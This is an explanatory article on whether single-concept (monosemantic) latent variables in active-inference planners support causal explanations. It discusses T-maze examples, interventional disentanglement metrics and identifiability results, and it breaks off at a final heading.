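# Latent variables that encode a single concept in planning models, and whether they support causal explanations

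## What is claimed about latent variables that each encode one concept?

Some AI systems plan their actions by using an internal model of their surroundings to predict where each possible course of action would lead, then choosing one based on those predictions. To predict well, such a system must estimate things it cannot see, such as what lies behind a closed door. It keeps these estimates in latent variables, which are quantities that a model infers but never observes directly. When a system learns its model from data, the latent variables are usually a long list of numbers, and people can't readily tell what each one represents. One proposal is to design the model so that each latent variable encodes a single concept that people already have, such as the position of an object. Researchers call such variables monosemantic. With them, an observer could explain a decision by naming the variable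 that led to it.

In *Active Inference*, a paper about what would make an AI system count as an agent, Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026) propose three criteria, which are intentionality, rationality and explainability. They write that explainability improves in models with "disentangled or modular latent states", where each state variable corresponds to a meaningful feature of the environment. They say such models support "monosemantic" planning representations and so make causal and semantic explanations easier. A causal explanation of a decision identifies which change in a variable would have changed the decision. A semantic explanation states what the variable means in terms a person understands.

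The whole claim takes up two sentences, and Wilson and colleagues report no experiment on it. They cite *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) for the word "monosemantic", but that paper studies a small language model, which predicts text and does not plan. The idea has some history among the same people. Albarracin, Hipólito and colleagues (2023) argued in *Designing explainable artificial intelligence with active inference* that the factors in a generative model carry explicit labels, so an auditor can read their contributions directly off the model's structure. They wrote that committing to such a model at one level "dissolves the explainability problem". That argument concerned variables that a designer had named, whereas the 2026 wording is broad enough to include models that learn their own variables.

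### Planning with a generative model

A generative model is a probability model of how hidden states produce observations. A world model predicts how the hidden state changes under an agent's actions. *World Models*, a survey by Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), distinguishes world models from other predictive models by three features: their predictions depend on the agent's action, a planner can chain the predictions over many steps, and the predictions are used to make a decision. In the systems that Wilson and colleagues discuss, one probability model is both the generative model and the world model.

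The standard setting is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a formal description of a task in which an agent acts step by step and gets only indirect evidence about the state it is in. Van Oostrum, Langer and Ay (2024), in *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time*, set out the parts that a planner needs. The likelihood $p(o \mid s)$ gives the probability of each observation $o$ in each hidden state $s$. The transition probabilities $p(s' \mid s, a)$ give the chance of each next state after an action $a$. A preference distribution $p_C(o)$ puts more weight on the observations that the agent should bring about. The agent's belief $q(s)$ is its current probability distribution over hidden states, and a policy $\pi$ is a sequence of future actions. (The vocabulary varies: Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Expected Free Energy-based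 Planning as Variational Inference*, call a fixed sequence of actions a plan, and keep "policy" for a rule that picks an action in each state.)

After each new observation the agent revises its belief by Bayes' rule:

$$q(s_t) \propto p(o_t \mid s_t) \sum_{s_{t-1}} p(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})\, q(s_{t-1})$$

The sum updates the old belief to account for the last action. The likelihood then gives more weight to states in which the new observation was more probable.

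Planners differ in how they score a policy. Active inference, a theory of perception and action from theoretical neuroscience, treats both as inference with a generative model. Da Costa, Parr and colleagues (2020), in *Active inference on discrete state-spaces*, describe two quantities that an active inference agent minimises. Variational free energy measures how badly the model fits past observations, and minimising it approximates the belief update above. Expected free energy scores the future. For a single step ahead it is

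$$G(\pi) = -\Big( \mathbb{E}_{q(o \mid \pi)}\big[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(s \mid o, \pi) \,\|\, q(s \mid \pi)\big) \big] + \mathbb{E}_{q(o \mid \pi)}\big[ \ln p_C(o) \big] \Big)$$

The first term, information gain, is how far the next observation would, on average, move the agent's belief about the hidden state. The second, utility, is the average log probability of the expected observations under the preferences. There is no separate reward function because, according to *Generalised free energy and active inference*, one can think of reward as the log probability of an observation. The agent then gives each policy a probability proportional to $e^{-G(\pi)}$ and samples one, so policies with lower expected free energy are more likely to be chosen. Nuijten and colleagues include a further term for what the agent would learn about the parameters of its own model by following a policy.

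Information gain is defined over latent variables, so how a designer or a training process divides up the hidden state can change which policies score well. Because an active inference agent uses its latent variables to choose policies, it is more plausible than in other models that these variables could be part of an explanation of its choices.

### The T-maze

The usual demonstration is a T-shaped maze. In *Active inference and learning*, a rat starts at the centre, and food is in either the left or the right arm. A cue in the stem shows which arm has the food. The rat has two moves and cannot leave an arm once it has entered, so the best plan is to read the cue first and then get the food.

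Van Oostrum and colleagues work through a numerical example in which the latent state has two named variables, the agent's location (centre, left arm, right arm or cue) and the reward condition (reward on the left or reward on the right). At the start the agent knows its location and gives each reward condition a probability of 0.5. Its preferences weight a reward at 3, no reward at 2 and a loss at 1. Adding up the probabilities of the sixteen possible two-move policies by first move gives about 30% for the cue, 27% for each arm and 15% for staying put. The cue's lead is narrow, largely because stepping into an arm also reveals where the reward is, though too late for the agent to use the information. Once the agent has read a cue that points right, it gives "reward on right" a probability of 1 and has nothing left to learn, so the right arm becomes the most likely choice.

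Because the agent samples its move, it would still go straight into one of the arms more than half the time at the start. Its beliefs and preferences explain how likely each move is, but they don't fully explain which one it makes, so any causal explanation of a single decision has to allow for the sampling.

Wilson and colleagues use a smaller version, with cheese in one arm and a shock in the other. The agent has three actions (left, right, cue) and four observations (cheese, shock, left arrow, right arrow). They limit its planning to one step, so it cannot foresee the trip to the cheese. It still goes to the cue, because the cue yields one bit of information.

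The experiment then measures empowerment, the maximum amount of information that an agent's choice of action can carry about its next observation. Empowerment is 1 bit at the start, 0 bits inside an arm, where every action leads to the same observation, and about 1.585 bits ($\log_2 3$) after the cue, when all three actions have distinct results. It describes how much control the agent has and depends only on the predicted link between actions and observations, so two models that make the same predictions score the same however each one divides its hidden state. The experiment does not test whether a latent variable has a single meaning, and one hidden state in the model it uses covers both arms.

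### From belief to action

Wilson and colleagues explain an action by tracing how the agent updates its beliefs, computes expected free energy with its preferences as weights, selects a policy, and acts. In the T-maze, this gives the easily understood explanation that the agent went right because it believed the cheese was there and preferred cheese to a shock. They link this form of explanation to the philosopher Donald Davidson, who held that a person's beliefs and desires both cause an action and make sense of it. The posterior distribution over hidden states stands in for belief, and the preference distribution for desire.

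An auditor can inspect such an agent's belief, its preferences and the score of each policy, and redo the calculation by hand. This is an advantage over a network that maps images straight to actions, which has no such intermediate steps.

But the chain does not establish what the variables mean. Da Costa and colleagues explain in a footnote that by beliefs they mean probability distributions over a variable, as opposed to beliefs in the everyday sense. The agent might, for example, have a distribution that puts probability 1 on the second value of the second variable. To describe this as "it believed the cheese was on the right", somebody has to establish that this value stands for cheese on the right and for nothing else. Without the names, every step of the calculation would still work, but the explanation would be only a statement about variable 2. The claim that the variables are monosemantic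 would fill this gap, so it deserves more than the two sentences it gets.

### Where the word comes from

Bricken and colleagues addressed a different problem, which is that single neurons in a neural network are often polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in their language model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A likely cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons.

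Bricken and colleagues' remedy was a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the first one's activity from a larger set of features, with only a few active at a time. In the run they studied most closely, they extracted 4,096 features from the 512 neurons of a one-layer model. One feature responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens (the short pieces of text a model reads) but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. Setting the feature to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. Fixing it at its highest observed value changed what the model wrote, in a way consistent with the feature representing Arabic script. There is therefore evidence about both what activates this feature and what it does. Bricken and colleagues say they picked it and a few others because they were easy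 to analyse.

There are two obstacles to applying this result to planners. First, Bricken and colleagues decomposed the model after training, whereas Wilson and colleagues discuss the variables a planner actually plans with. Second, Bricken and colleagues also tried to train models that were monosemantic from the outset, and gave up. They explain why with a toy case in which one on-off neuron helps predict which of four equally likely tokens comes next. If the neuron fires for one token only, the average prediction error (the cross-entropy loss) is $\frac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.8$. If it fires for two, the error is $\ln 2 \approx 0.7$, so training favours the neuron with two meanings. A model can therefore predict better by mixing concepts, and training may push a planner that learns its own latent variables to do the same. This does not mean that planners must be polysemantic, because the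 effect depends on the kind of loss, and Bricken and colleagues note that a squared-error loss may not produce it.

Features of this sort are also less stable than the Arabic example suggests. Bricken and colleagues found a close match for that feature in a second model that differed only in its random starting point. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared whole sets of features, using autoencoders trained on small amounts of data and a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For one language model, only 2% of features strictly matched the reference at 5 million tokens and 29% at 50 million, even though the smaller autoencoders reconstructed the model's activity almost as well. The paper also cites earlier work in which changing only the random seed produced substantially different features.

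### Monosemantic, disentangled and modular

Wilson and colleagues move from "disentangled or modular" states to "monosemantic" ones as if the terms were interchangeable, but the three words mean different things. A latent state is modular when it has parts with separate roles or dynamics. A learned model of the T-maze could have one block of numbers for the agent and another for the maze, even if a single number in the maze block rises when the cheese is on the right and also when the light is bright. The object-centric models that Zidan and colleagues describe are modular in this way, because each slot holds one object and all of its properties.

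In a disentangled representation, each variable responds to at most one factor, meaning one property of the environment that can vary. This rules out the number that mixes cheese and light, but a variable's factor may still be one that people have no name for. A monosemantic variable must encode only one concept, and people must be able to interpret that concept.

The literature uses these terms more loosely. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, use "disentanglement" for the process of turning polysemantic signals into monosemantic components, which makes disentanglement and monosemanticity nearly the same thing. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which applies the sparse-autoencoder method to a much larger language model, instead contrasts disentanglement research with the autoencoder work. Disentanglement research generally assumes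 that there are no more features than dimensions, while the autoencoder work assumes that there are more. This matters for a planner because one with 32 latent variables cannot give each of 40 independent concepts its own variable.

The claim in Wilson and colleagues depends on the premise that each state variable "corresponds to a meaningful environmental feature". If that correspondence is exact and exclusive, the variables are monosemantic more or less by definition. It remains unclear which planners meet this condition, and Zidan and colleagues still list learning latent dimensions that match interpretable physical factors among the unsolved problems of world models.

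### Three things that have to be true

The claim holds for a particular planner only if a latent variable has one meaning, people can find out what that meaning is, and the variable causes the decision it is supposed to explain. Any one of these conditions can fail while the other two hold, and the T-maze is simple enough to show how.

Suppose a variable is 1 when the cheese is on the right, and also whenever the agent has just left the cue. Reporting that the agent "believed the cheese was on the right" whenever the variable is 1 would then sometimes be wrong, since the agent may just have left the cue.

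Suppose that the variable encodes exactly one concept, and that an observer has labelled it "cheese on the right". In every maze so far, the arrow at the cue has pointed to the cheese, so the label has always fitted. But the variable might equally well encode "the arrow points right". Until someone tests it in a maze where the arrow points away from the cheese, the observer can't tell which concept it encodes, and the label may be wrong.

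Finally, a variable may encode the position of the cheese and carry the right name, but belong to an agent whose preferences rank cheese and shock equally. After reading the cue, this agent holds a correct belief about where the cheese is, but both arms have the same expected free energy, so it picks between them at random. If it happens to go right, "it went right because it believed the cheese was there" sounds as convincing as before, but it is false, because the opposite belief would have left the odds unchanged. An observer could not find the mistake by looking at the belief alone, and would have to change the belief and see whether that affects the choice. Cirillo and colleagues accordingly treat such interventions as a separate step from disentangling a representation.

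## When does a latent variable encode a single concept?

A latent variable can correlate with a property of the environment that it doesn't encode. In *Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms*, Suter, Miladinović and colleagues (2018) describe a robot that trains on 3D-printed objects, where the printer can make certain shapes only in some colours. A variable that encodes only shape would still correlate with colour in the robot's training data. Suter and colleagues therefore define disentanglement by intervention. When someone holds fixed the factor that a variable encodes and changes the others, the variable must not change. For example, someone could paint an object a new colour and check whether the robot's shape variable changes.

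### The interventional test

In this setting, factors $G_1, \dots, G_n$ generate each observation, and a model encodes the observation into variables $M_1, \dots, M_k$. The factors may be correlated, as shape and colour are for the robot, but no factor causes another. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, write the test in terms of post-interventional disagreement (PIDA):

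$$\mathrm{PIDA}(G_i, M_j \mid g_i, g_{-i}) = d\big(p(M_j \mid do(G_i \leftarrow g_i)),\; p(M_j \mid do(G_i \leftarrow g_i, G_{-i} \leftarrow g_{-i}))\big)$$

Here $do(G_i \leftarrow g_i)$ means setting factor $G_i$ to the value $g_i$ from outside, and $G_{-i}$ is all the other factors. PIDA compares the variable's distribution when only $G_i$ is fixed and the others vary as usual with its distribution when the others are fixed too. Suter and colleagues defined $d$ as the distance between the two distributions' means. Marconato and colleagues allow any measure of difference between the whole distributions, so a change in spread also counts.

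PIDA covers a single setting of the factors. The expected maximal version (EMPIDA) takes the setting of the other factors that disturbs the variable most, and averages the result over the values of $G_i$:

$$\mathrm{EMPIDA}(G_i, M_j) = \mathbb{E}_{g_i}\Big[\max_{g_{-i}} \mathrm{PIDA}(G_i, M_j \mid g_i, g_{-i})\Big]$$

If $\mathrm{EMPIDA}(G_i, M_j)$ is zero, fixing $G_i$ completely insulates $M_j$ from everything else. A representation is disentangled when every variable has at least one factor that insulates it in this way, that is, when $\max_j \min_i \mathrm{EMPIDA}(G_i, M_j) = 0$. EMPIDA uses a maximum because a shape variable that ignores most colours but changes sharply for one would still misrepresent objects of that colour.

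The definition suits planners less well than image encoders. In the T-maze, the belief that the cheese is on the right goes from 0.5 to 1 when the agent reads the cue, although the cheese hasn't moved. Taken literally, the belief fails the test because it responds to the agent's location as well as to the cheese. But this isn't a flaw in what the variable means, since a sensible belief has to depend on the evidence. Suter and colleagues and Marconato and colleagues had in mind models that encode one observation at a time. For a planner, the test should probably compare only moments when the agent has enough evidence to know where the cheese is.

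### From disentanglement to concept alignment

A variable can respond to a single factor and still be hard to understand. Marconato and colleagues imagine a person with a set of knobs, each of which controls one concept that the person already has. The person turns a knob and watches the model's variables. If it's clear which variable goes with which knob, the person can give the variable the knob's name. Marconato and colleagues say a representation is aligned with the person's concepts when each variable that is supposed to be interpretable has the form

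$$M_j = \mu_j(G_{\pi(j)}, N_j)$$

where $\pi(j)$ picks out one factor that the person understands and $N_j$ is independent noise. There are two conditions:

- **D1 (no mixing).** As long as $G_{\pi(j)}$ is fixed, $M_j$ stays the same however anyone sets the other factors.
- **D2 (a monotonic map).** As $G_{\pi(j)}$ increases, the average value of $M_j$ either always rises or always falls.

D1 is equivalent to disentanglement. If $M_j$ depends only on $G_1$, then setting the other factors while $G_1$ is fixed doesn't change $M_j$, so the two distributions in PIDA are the same and EMPIDA is zero. If $M_j$ depends on both $G_1$ and $G_2$, then fixing either one still leaves $M_j$ sensitive to the other. No single factor brings EMPIDA to zero, so $M_j$ fails both tests.

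D2 makes alignment strictly stronger because it rules out variables that depend on one factor in a way nobody could follow. It also rules out the trivial case of a variable that never changes, which passes D1 because no factor affects it, but gives an observer no information. Alignment does allow duplicates. For example, a model might store the same temperature in two variables, one in Celsius and one in Fahrenheit, and a person could name both.

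### Two ways to encode a position

Suppose the cheese can lie anywhere in a square room, at a distance $x$ east and $y$ north of the centre. The two positions are independent and uniformly distributed, with a variance of 1, so each runs from about −1.73 to 1.73. A model encodes them as

$$u = \frac{x + y}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v = \frac{x - y}{\sqrt{2}}$$

This is a rotation (with one axis flipped) that loses no information, since $x = (u+v)/\sqrt{2}$ and $y = (u-v)/\sqrt{2}$. A probe (a small model trained to read a known quantity from another model's internal state) would decode both positions perfectly. But each variable has an absolute correlation of only $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$ with either position.

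We can apply the interventional test to $u$ by fixing $x$ at 0 and letting $y$ vary. The average value of $u$ is then 0. Moving the cheese to the north wall, where $y = 1.73$, raises $u$ to 1.22. The shift is the same for every other value of $x$, so $\mathrm{EMPIDA}(x, u) \approx 1.22$ when $d$ is the distance between averages. By symmetry, $\mathrm{EMPIDA}(y, u)$ is also 1.22. Fixing either factor doesn't insulate $u$ from the other, so D1 fails. An observer who had labelled $u$ "how far east the cheese is" would see it rise when the cheese moved north. Without labels, the training data may not favour learning $x$ and $y$ over $u$ and $v$.

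A variable can also fail in the opposite way, satisfying D1 but not D2. Suppose we divide the room from west to east into four strips of equal width, then move the first strip to third place, the second to first, the third to fourth and the fourth to second. Let $s$ be the cheese's east–west position after this reshuffle, and leave $y$ as it is. Changing $y$ can't affect $s$, so D1 holds and EMPIDA is zero. D2 fails because, as the cheese moves east from one strip to the next, $s$ drops, then jumps up, then drops again. The correlation between $s$ and $x$ is only $1/16$, although anyone who knows how the strips were reordered could work out $x$ exactly from $s$.

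A patient person could learn the code if there were four strips, but nobody could if there were four thousand. Monotonicity is therefore a conservative test of whether a variable is simple enough to follow, and some variables that people could understand will fail it. The test also doesn't apply to concepts such as shape, whose values have no order.

### Whose concepts?

So far, the person's concepts have been the same as the factors that generated the data, but Marconato and colleagues argue that the two often differ. For example, biological processes make an apple look ripe, but most people have no concept of them. A colour-blind observer can't tell apart certain wavelengths even though they affect the image. Concepts also vary between people: a doctor may need the word "intraepithelial" in an explanation that would mean nothing to a patient. Interpretability therefore depends on the map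 from a particular person's concepts to the model's variables, and D1 and D2 apply to that map in the same way.

To someone who thinks of the room in terms of its diagonals, the rotated coordinate $u$ is a single concept and $x$ is a mixture. Whether a variable is monosemantic depends partly on who is reading it, so even a variable that perfectly matches one of a simulator's factors may mix concepts for some users.

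Marconato and colleagues also loosen the definition so that a group of variables can correspond to a group of concepts. Mixing is allowed within a group but not between groups, and people must be able to understand the mapping. They accept a rotation of coordinates, so $u$ and $v$ together would count as a two-variable encoding of "position". The looser definition also covers a model that uses several on-off variables for one category. The shape of a nose and the colour of the sky shouldn't be grouped, because people wouldn't expect them to change together. This version is more realistic, but it gives up part of Wilson and colleagues' claim that each state variable has its own meaning.

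It is harder to tell whether a variable encodes a single concept when the concepts depend on one another. For example, heating a piece of metal changes its colour. If a model has one variable for temperature and one for colour, changing the temperature will change both variables, even if each encodes only one concept. An observer might wrongly conclude that the colour variable also encodes temperature. To test this, the observer can set the colour directly, so that it no longer depends on temperature, and check whether the colour variable still responds to heat.

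Even if both variables pass, the model may get the relation between them wrong. Suppose its internal rules contain no link from temperature to colour. When someone heats the real metal, both variables change, because the model's input shows the new colour. But when someone raises the temperature variable inside the model, the colour variable doesn't change. A planner predicts the results of its actions by running its own model forward, so it would wrongly predict that heating the metal leaves the colour unchanged, even though both variables are correctly named. To exclude this, Marconato and colleagues add a consistency condition, under which intervening on a person's concept and then translating the result into the model's variables must give the same values as making the matching intervention inside the model.

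### What the usual scores miss

Researchers seldom report EMPIDA. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, reviewed 62 papers on causal representation learning and a related field, nonlinear independent component analysis. Of these, 25 used the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which pairs each factor with a different variable and averages the correlations under the best pairing:

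$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{1}{n} \max_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big|\mathrm{corr}(G_i, M_{\pi(i)})\big|$$

Another nine used $R^2$, the share of the factors' variance that a probe can predict from all the variables together. Two used DCI, which stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. To compute it, a researcher trains a probe to predict each factor and records how important each variable was for the prediction. If $p_{ji}$ is the share of variable $M_j$'s total importance that belongs to factor $G_i$, the variable's disentanglement score is

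$$D_j = 1 + \frac{1}{\log n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_{ji} \log p_{ji}$$

A latent variable's disentanglement score is 1 if the variable helps to predict only one factor and 0 if it helps equally with all of them. The overall score gives more weight to variables that matter more for the predictions. Completeness uses the same calculation with variables and factors swapped, and measures whether a factor is encoded in one variable or several. Informativeness measures how well the probe predicts the factors from the latent variables.

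The mutual information gap (MIG) did not appear in any of the 62 papers, but is well known in work on disentanglement. For each factor, it finds the two variables that carry the most information about that factor, subtracts the second variable's information from the first's, and divides by the factor's entropy so that the maximum is 1.

These are the values for the two encodings of the cheese's position, assuming plenty of data and, for MIG, positions rounded to a fine grid:

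| Score | $u$ and $v$ (mixed) | $s$ and $y$ (scrambled) |
|---|---|---|
| EMPIDA, worst variable | 1.22 | 0 |
| $R^2$, linear probe | 1 | 0.50 |
| MCC | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| MIG | 0 | 1 |
| DCI disentanglement, flexible probe | 0 | 1 |

MCC ranks the mixed encoding above the unmixed one, and a linear $R^2$ gives the mixed encoding a perfect score. MIG and DCI detect the mixing but give the scrambled variable a perfect score, so they don't test D2. No score in the table, including EMPIDA, distinguishes aligned variables from both mixed and scrambled ones.

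Another weakness of MIG is that it compares the variables for each factor but not the factors for each variable. If a model has one variable that records which of the room's four corners the cheese is in, and a second that is always zero, MIG is 1 even though the first variable mixes two concepts. This is because the first variable determines both the east–west and the north–south position, while the second carries no information. For a temperature stored in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, MIG is 0 because the two variables carry the same information about it.

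Omissions are another problem. Joshi and colleagues show that MCC and DCI's disentanglement score can both reach 1 when a model leaves out most of the factors, as long as it encodes the rest cleanly. A planner with a perfect variable for the cheese and none for the shock could score 1 on both. Informativeness and $R^2$ would fall in that case, which is a good reason to report one of them as well.

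Correlated factors make MCC even less reliable. Suppose the two variables are $x + \tfrac{1}{2}y$ and $\tfrac{1}{2}x + y$. By the formula that Joshi and colleagues derive, MCC is 0.89 when $x$ and $y$ are independent and 0.99 when their correlation is 0.9, although the mixing is the same. For the equal mixture of $u$ and $v$, correlation instead lowers MCC from 0.71 to 0.60. So a high MCC on correlated data, which most real environments produce, is weak evidence that variables are separate.

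MIG shrinks under correlation even for a perfect encoding, because the variable for $y$ carries some information about $x$. DCI's disentanglement score drops close to zero for mixed encodings, which makes them hard to tell apart from useless ones. When one factor completely determines another, a flexible probe can predict either factor from either variable, so DCI also gives a perfect encoding a lower score. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes the Oracle Impurity Score, which allows for dependence already in the data by comparing how well learned concepts predict each true concept with how well the true concepts predict one another. If bald people in a set of photographs often have beards, the score doesn't penalise a model merely for reproducing that pattern.

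For correlated factors, Joshi and colleagues recommend $R^2$, which was the most stable score in their tests. But $R^2$ measures whether a probe can recover the factors from the whole latent state. It cannot distinguish $x$ and $y$ from $u$ and $v$, so it doesn't show whether each variable has one meaning.

The number of latent variables also affects the scores. With many variables and few samples, some variable will correlate with any given factor by chance. Joshi and colleagues scored random noise and got an MCC of 0.83 when there were half as many variables as samples. They advise against trusting MCC unless there are at least ten samples per variable, and suggest publishing the score of a random encoder for comparison. DCI can be inflated in another way. For one kind of linear mixture, its disentanglement score rose from about 0.42 to 0.80 as the number of variables went from 1.5 to 10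 times the number of factors. Their experiments used artificial encoders with continuous factors, so it's unclear how far the exact figures apply to trained planners or to discrete models like the T-maze.

Marconato and colleagues suggest measuring D1 and D2 separately. For D1, they point to the interventional robustness score of Suter and colleagues, which rescales EMPIDA so that 1 means that other factors have no effect on a variable and 0 means that fixing the variable's own factor does not reduce their effect. The variable $u$ scores 0.5 because other factors can shift it by 1.22, about half of its largest possible deviation from its mean (2.45). For D2, one can change a single factor by various amounts and check whether larger changes go with larger changes in the representation.

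There is some evidence that the interventional score detects effects that the other scores miss. Suter and colleagues trained five models, each with ten latent variables, on images of simple shapes. One variable tracked the size of the shape almost linearly. It was in the top 18% on a score based on a probe's importances and in the top third on one based on mutual information, but in the bottom 4% for robustness, because changing the shape's position or orientation could still change the variable a lot. The individual effects were noisy and partly cumulative, so scores that consider one factor at a time missed them. The method's main limitation is that it needs known factors. Researchers can estimate the score from recorded data if the factors are labelled and don't cause one another, and in a simulator they can set the factors directly.

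### Coordinates and directions

Everything above concerns the coordinates of the latent state, the individual numbers that a model stores and calculates with. Each feature that Bricken and colleagues extracted with sparse autoencoders instead responds to a direction, which is a weighted combination of many coordinates.

In the rotated position example, neither $u$ nor $v$ encodes $x$, but the direction $(u+v)/\sqrt{2}$ encodes $x$ and nothing else. A latent state can therefore contain a monosemantic direction but no monosemantic variables. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, found something similar in two language models. Sparse features had high disentanglement scores for four known concepts, while the models' original coordinates did not. However, the features had low completeness because each concept was spread over many of them. Changing one feature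 also often affected several concepts.

A direction may be good enough for an explanation, but someone first has to show that the planner's calculation depends on it. The planner's coordinates don't need this extra evidence because they are already part of the calculation. Marconato and colleagues distinguish alignment, which relates an extracted concept to a person's concepts, from faithfulness, which relates it to what the model computes. An extracted feature can be aligned without being faithful. Changing a direction also means changing several coordinates at once. To move the encoded cheese one unit east, an experimenter has to raise both $u$ and $v$ by 0.71, because raising $u$ alone would move it north as well.

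## Can single-concept variables be recovered from data without labels?

Suppose a planner learns its latent variables from camera images of the room that aren't labeled with the cheese's position. It may learn one variable for the east–west position $x$ and one for the north–south position $y$, or it may learn the mixtures $u$ and $v$. Whether the data determine which pair it learns is a question of identifiability. A model is identifiable if only one setting of its parameters produces a given distribution of observations. Neural networks rarely meet that standard, so researchers usually use a weaker one that treats two models as equivalent if they differ only in harmless ways.

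The useful standard for single-concept variables is component-wise recovery, in which each learned variable is an invertible function of one true factor and the variables may come in any order. If the function is continuous and the factor ranges over an interval, the function either always rises or always falls. The variable then meets both D1 and D2, as long as people understand the factor. Recovery up to a rotation is weaker because it allows $u$ and $v$.

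### The rotation argument

Many latent variable models start from a standard Gaussian prior, in which the variables are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, use this prior to show what goes wrong. Its density is

$$p(z) = (2\pi)^{-n/2}\, e^{-\|z\|^2/2}$$

which depends only on the distance of $z$ from the origin. A rotation $R$ doesn't change that distance, so the rotated variables $\tilde z = Rz$ have the same distribution as $z$. Now suppose a decoder $g$ turns latent variables into observations, $x = g(z)$. A second decoder, $\tilde g(\tilde z) = g(R^\top \tilde z)$, first undoes the rotation and then does the same as $g$:

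$$\tilde g(\tilde z) = g(R^\top R z) = g(z)$$

Each possible observation has the same probability under one model as under the other, so no amount of data can distinguish them. For example, one model could store $x$ and $y$, and the other could store $u$ and $v$, the coordinates after a 45° rotation.

The agent's behaviour wouldn't reveal the difference either. If the second model's transition probabilities rotate to match, both models make the same predictions about observations, so utility is the same. An invertible change of variables also leaves information gain unchanged. Every policy therefore has the same expected free energy in both models.

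Choosing a different prior doesn't solve the problem. If the cheese is equally likely to be anywhere in a square room, a uniform prior over the square rules out a 45° rotation, which would turn the square into a diamond, but it still allows other mixtures of the two coordinates. For example, one can transform each coordinate so that its distribution is Gaussian, rotate the pair by 45°, and map each result back to a uniform distribution over the original range. The two new variables are still independent. When the cheese is at the centre of the room, both are 0. Moving it one unit east raises both to 0.74, while moving it one unit north raises the first to 0.74 and lowers the second to −0.74.

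### What Locatello and colleagues changed

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved a general version of this result in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018). For any prior with a density and two or more independent variables, infinitely many invertible functions mix every variable with every other and leave the distribution unchanged. They restate the theorem in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), where they limit it to independent variables but expect a similar result for other priors. Khemakhem and colleagues show that a model with any fixed prior is unidentifiable.

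Locatello and colleagues tested six methods then in use for learning disentangled variables without labels. Each method adds a penalty to a variational autoencoder (VAE), which encodes each observation as a distribution over latent variables and learns to reconstruct the observation while keeping those distributions close to a prior. They trained more than 12,000 models, using six penalty strengths, seven data sets and 50 random seeds. On average, the choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed.

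This meant that even a good method often produced a bad model, and the researchers found no reliable way to identify good models without labels. Reconstruction error and similar measures helped little. The researchers also took the settings that had scored best in one run and reused them with another seed. The resulting models did at least as well as a randomly chosen model 80.7% of the time on the same data set and metric, but only 59.3% of the time on a different data set, and 54.9% when the metric changed too.

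Locatello and colleagues left open whether disentanglement could work on real data, which may have structure that a method can exploit. They asked researchers to state what structure their methods assume, and suggested interaction, weak supervision and change over time as promising sources of it. Several groups have proved that information of this kind can remove the ambiguity.

### Three kinds of extra information

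Khemakhem and colleagues add an auxiliary variable, such as a class label or the time of the observation. The latent variables are independent for each value of the auxiliary variable, but their distributions change with it. Suppose that on some days the cheese's position varies mostly from east to west, with a variance of 1.5 for $x$ and 0.5 for $y$, and on other days the variances are swapped. The covariance of $u$ and $v$ is half the difference between the two variances, which is 0.5 on the first kind of day and −0.5 on the second, so a model that requires independent variables on each day can't use $u$ and $v$.

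The theorem requires enough variety in these changes. For $n$ Gaussian variables whose means and variances both change, the auxiliary variable must take at least $2n + 1$ values. If only the means change, the variables can still be rotated. In a simulation with five latent variables and 40 time segments, the method reached an MCC above 0.95, while three VAEs without the auxiliary variable failed to recover the factors. Khemakhem and colleagues originally claimed that the theorem also covered discrete observations, but withdrew the claim after finding an error in the proof. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to the T-maze, whose observations are discrete.

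A second kind of information is a record of interventions. *CITRIS* (Lippe, Magliacane and colleagues, 2022) trains a model on image sequences and a list of which factors someone changed at each step, but not their new values. The model assigns each latent variable to one factor and predicts the variable's distribution from the previous state and whether someone intervened on that factor. The model may be unable to separate two factors that always change together or that nobody ever changes.

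CITRIS recovers only the part of a factor that the interventions affect, so the variables it learns depend on which interventions were made. In one example, an intervention moves a ball from one box to another but keeps its position within the box. CITRIS then learns a variable for which box the ball is in, and stores the position within the box among its leftover variables.

On rendered images of seven objects, the best version of CITRIS predicted each factor from its assigned group of variables with an average $R^2$ of 0.98. The strongest match to a wrong factor averaged only 0.04. CITRIS uses groups because a factor such as position can take up several variables. In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (2025), however, CITRIS failed to recover the known factors from either real data or synthetic images, for reasons that remain unclear.

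Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues (2021), in *Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization*, rely instead on the fact that most things affect only a few others. Their example has a tree, a robot and a ball, with a remote control that steers the robot. Each object's position depends on its own previous position. The robot can bump into the tree, and the ball can bounce off the tree or the robot. That makes six links between positions, plus one from the remote control to the robot.

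If a model mixes the robot's and the ball's positions into two variables, each variable depends on the tree, the remote control and both mixtures, which raises the total number of links from seven to nine. Penalising links therefore favours the model that keeps the objects separate. This can work even for Gaussian variables when only their means change, a case in which Khemakhem and colleagues' method leaves a rotation undetermined. But the true links must be sparse in the right pattern. If the remote control moved everything and every object affected every other, mixing the objects' positions would add no links. Lachapelle and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data.

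### Prediction alone leaves a rotation

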